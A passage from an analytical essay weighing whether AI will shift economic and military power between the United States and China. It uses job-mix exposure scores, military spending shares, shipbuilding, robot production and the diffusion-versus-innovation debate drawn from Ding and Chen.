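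| Prices | Japan, early 1990s | China now |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 0.71 × 1.42 = 1.0 | 0.65 × 0.16 = 0.1 |
| Adjusted for local prices | 0.43 × 0.85 = 0.4 | 1.3 × 0.33 = 0.4 |

At market exchange rates, Ding is right by a wide margin, but after adjusting for prices, China is already about where Japan was. Price-adjusted figures are better for comparing spending on soldiers' pay and home-built ships, which a government buys at local prices, while market rates are better for imported oil or chips.

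Beckley's measure of power multiplies GDP by GDP per person. AI would raise both, so the 6.5% American gain would raise the country's score by about 13% (1.065 × 1.065 = 1.134). People who accept this measure should expect AI to affect national power more than its effect on GDP suggests.

Extra output may also come from industries that contribute little to fighting a long war. Such a war requires shells, drones, ships and repairs, which a more productive insurance industry does not supply. China builds about half of the world's commercial shipping by tonnage, and the United States builds well under 1%. If most of the American gain came from office work, the United States would be richer but hardly better at replacing lost ships. It could spend the extra money on shipyards, and displaced claims processors could learn to weld, but that takes years. The gain would therefore help in a rivalry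 that lasts decades, but not much in a war that starts soon.

China would gain less, but industrial AI would put more of that gain directly into factories. A country could therefore fall behind in total output and still improve its position in a war, as long as the factory gains actually happen.

A government's choices about military spending can easily outweigh the whole effect. Suppose the United States spends 3% of GDP on its military and China 1.7%, roughly in line with outside estimates. If those shares stayed constant, a 15% gain in US GDP would raise American military spending by 0.45% of today's US GDP, while an 8% gain in China's GDP would raise Chinese military spending by about 0.09% of today's US GDP. To make up the difference, China would have to spend roughly another 0.5% of its own GDP on its military. That is a lot of money, but many countries have added much more when they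 felt threatened.

Militaries also have to adopt AI, and a country's job mix has little to do with how they do it, because an army has its own clerks, mechanics, supply officers, secret records and way of buying things. A country with few bookkeepers could still have excellent AI in its air defenses. Ding told the senators that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still struggle to adopt it throughout its branches. He also conceded that the diffusion argument is mainly about economic competition, and that judging countries by their innovation may be right for military power.

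### A lead in building AI

Ding describes competition in AI as a marathon, in which countries spread the technology over decades. Many American national security officials see it as a sprint. They think the first country to build AI that improves itself could gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage within a few years, before the slower country had trained its engineers.

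This view depends on AI speeding up AI research. Ding told The New Bazaar that people could reasonably think AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because each generation of AI systems might help labs build a better one.

When AI progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a lab further behind. If a Chinese lab is always six months behind an American one and both double their speed, those six months contain as much improvement as a year used to. If only the American lab doubles its speed, the gap after a year is worth 18 months of progress at the old speed. Chinese labs may not be able to speed up as easily, since Guo and Xu put China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15%, compared with 75% for the United States. But Chinese chipmakers are responding, and Chen reports that their share of the domestic AI chip market has risen from under 10% before the 2022 American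 export controls to nearly 50%.

Ding replies that better systems still need people to deploy and monitor them, and companies have to reorganize around them. Chen makes the same point with Tesla, which had excellent self-driving software but needed years of work in factories and with suppliers to mass-produce competitive cars.

A rough calculation shows how wider use of AI could make up for weaker models. Suppose American models save 20% of the cost of a task and Chinese ones 15%, and American firms use them in 30% of the work AI can help with. Using the exposure scores of 0.323 for the United States and 0.26 for China as if they were cost shares, the American gain is 0.323 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 1.9%. Chinese firms could match it, but they would have to use AI in about 50% of the suitable work (0.26 × 0.50 × 0.15), well above the American 30%.

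The reply works for most of the economy, but less well for uses of AI that need very few people. A small team with a much better AI model could find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, design weapons or do AI research, regardless of how widely the country's other workers used AI. In The New Bazaar interview, Ding describes the worry as an army of 100 million AI programmers carrying out cyberattacks. If power came from uses like these, a country's job mix and diffusion capacity would be almost irrelevant. Ding is unsure, and says neither view is definitively right.

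Better AI could also do some of the work of adopting AI. Eighty people spent a year cleaning up drawings for the Qingdao mold factory, a task AI agents are getting good at. Agents that could do most of this work would speed up adoption, especially in places with few engineers. A lead in building AI would then speed up adoption, but it would do so for everyone with access to the models, including firms abroad.

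Some American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, CSIS notes. Chinese firms can't officially get the best American models, but they can download Chinese ones that are good enough for most office work. A lead in building AI gives a country a much smaller economic advantage if its rivals can use something nearly as good for a fraction of the price. The lead matters more if the country keeps its best models to itself, as it probably would with anything that gave it a military advantage.

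### How long today's jobs will matter

AI may not remain mostly a tool for desk work, and Chinese companies in particular are trying to extend it to other work. A report by the American think tank RAND compared 1,181 AI developers in China and the United States (summarized in Zhou 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). Chinese developers are more often in robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transport and energy, while American ones are more often in software, healthcare, scientific research and cybersecurity. The comparison covers companies that make AI products, and buyers may not want those products yet.

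The simplified exposure calculation shows what success would do to the American advantage. In that calculation, the gap between two countries is the difference in their white-collar shares multiplied by the difference between the scores of white-collar and other jobs. With 61% white-collar workers in the United States and 36% in China:

- **Today:** 0.25 × (0.425 − 0.183) = 0.061
- **AI gets better at physical work, and its score rises to 0.3:** 0.25 × (0.425 − 0.3) = 0.031
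- **AI gets better only at office work, and its score rises to 0.6:** 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.183) = 0.104

The American advantage from job mix would start to shrink once AI improved faster at physical work than at desk work, and would disappear if physical work caught up completely. For now, software agents that can carry out long computer tasks probably widen the advantage, because most of what they can do is office work.

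Chen says that humanoid robots still have trouble matching the dexterity of a human hand, and that models trained mainly on text aren't good enough at judging distances or predicting how objects will move. Chen thinks these problems could be solved in five to ten years but doesn't predict that they will be.

Companies would then have to build the robots. Several Chinese makers have passed 1,000 units. If five of them each made 1,000 this year, and their combined annual output doubled every year, they would take about eight years to make 1.2 million, or one for every 100 Chinese factory workers. Output could grow faster, as it did for electric cars, and ordinary robot arms with better software would not need a new kind of body. But AI seems unlikely to do a large share of the world's physical work before the mid-2030s unless progress in robotics speeds up a lot.

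Countries' job mixes will change while AI spreads. If China's white-collar share rose by half a percentage point a year, it would gain ten points in 20 years and close two-fifths of the gap with the United States. Electricity took about four decades from the first dynamo to have a clear effect on American productivity. If AI took that long, today's job mix would be a poor guide to which country gained most, but it would be a better guide if AI spread within ten years, because countries can't change their job mix that quickly. Even then, the United States' advantage may not last. AI might cut American office jobs just as robots became useful in China, which would then have more to gain because it has more factories and cheaper robots.
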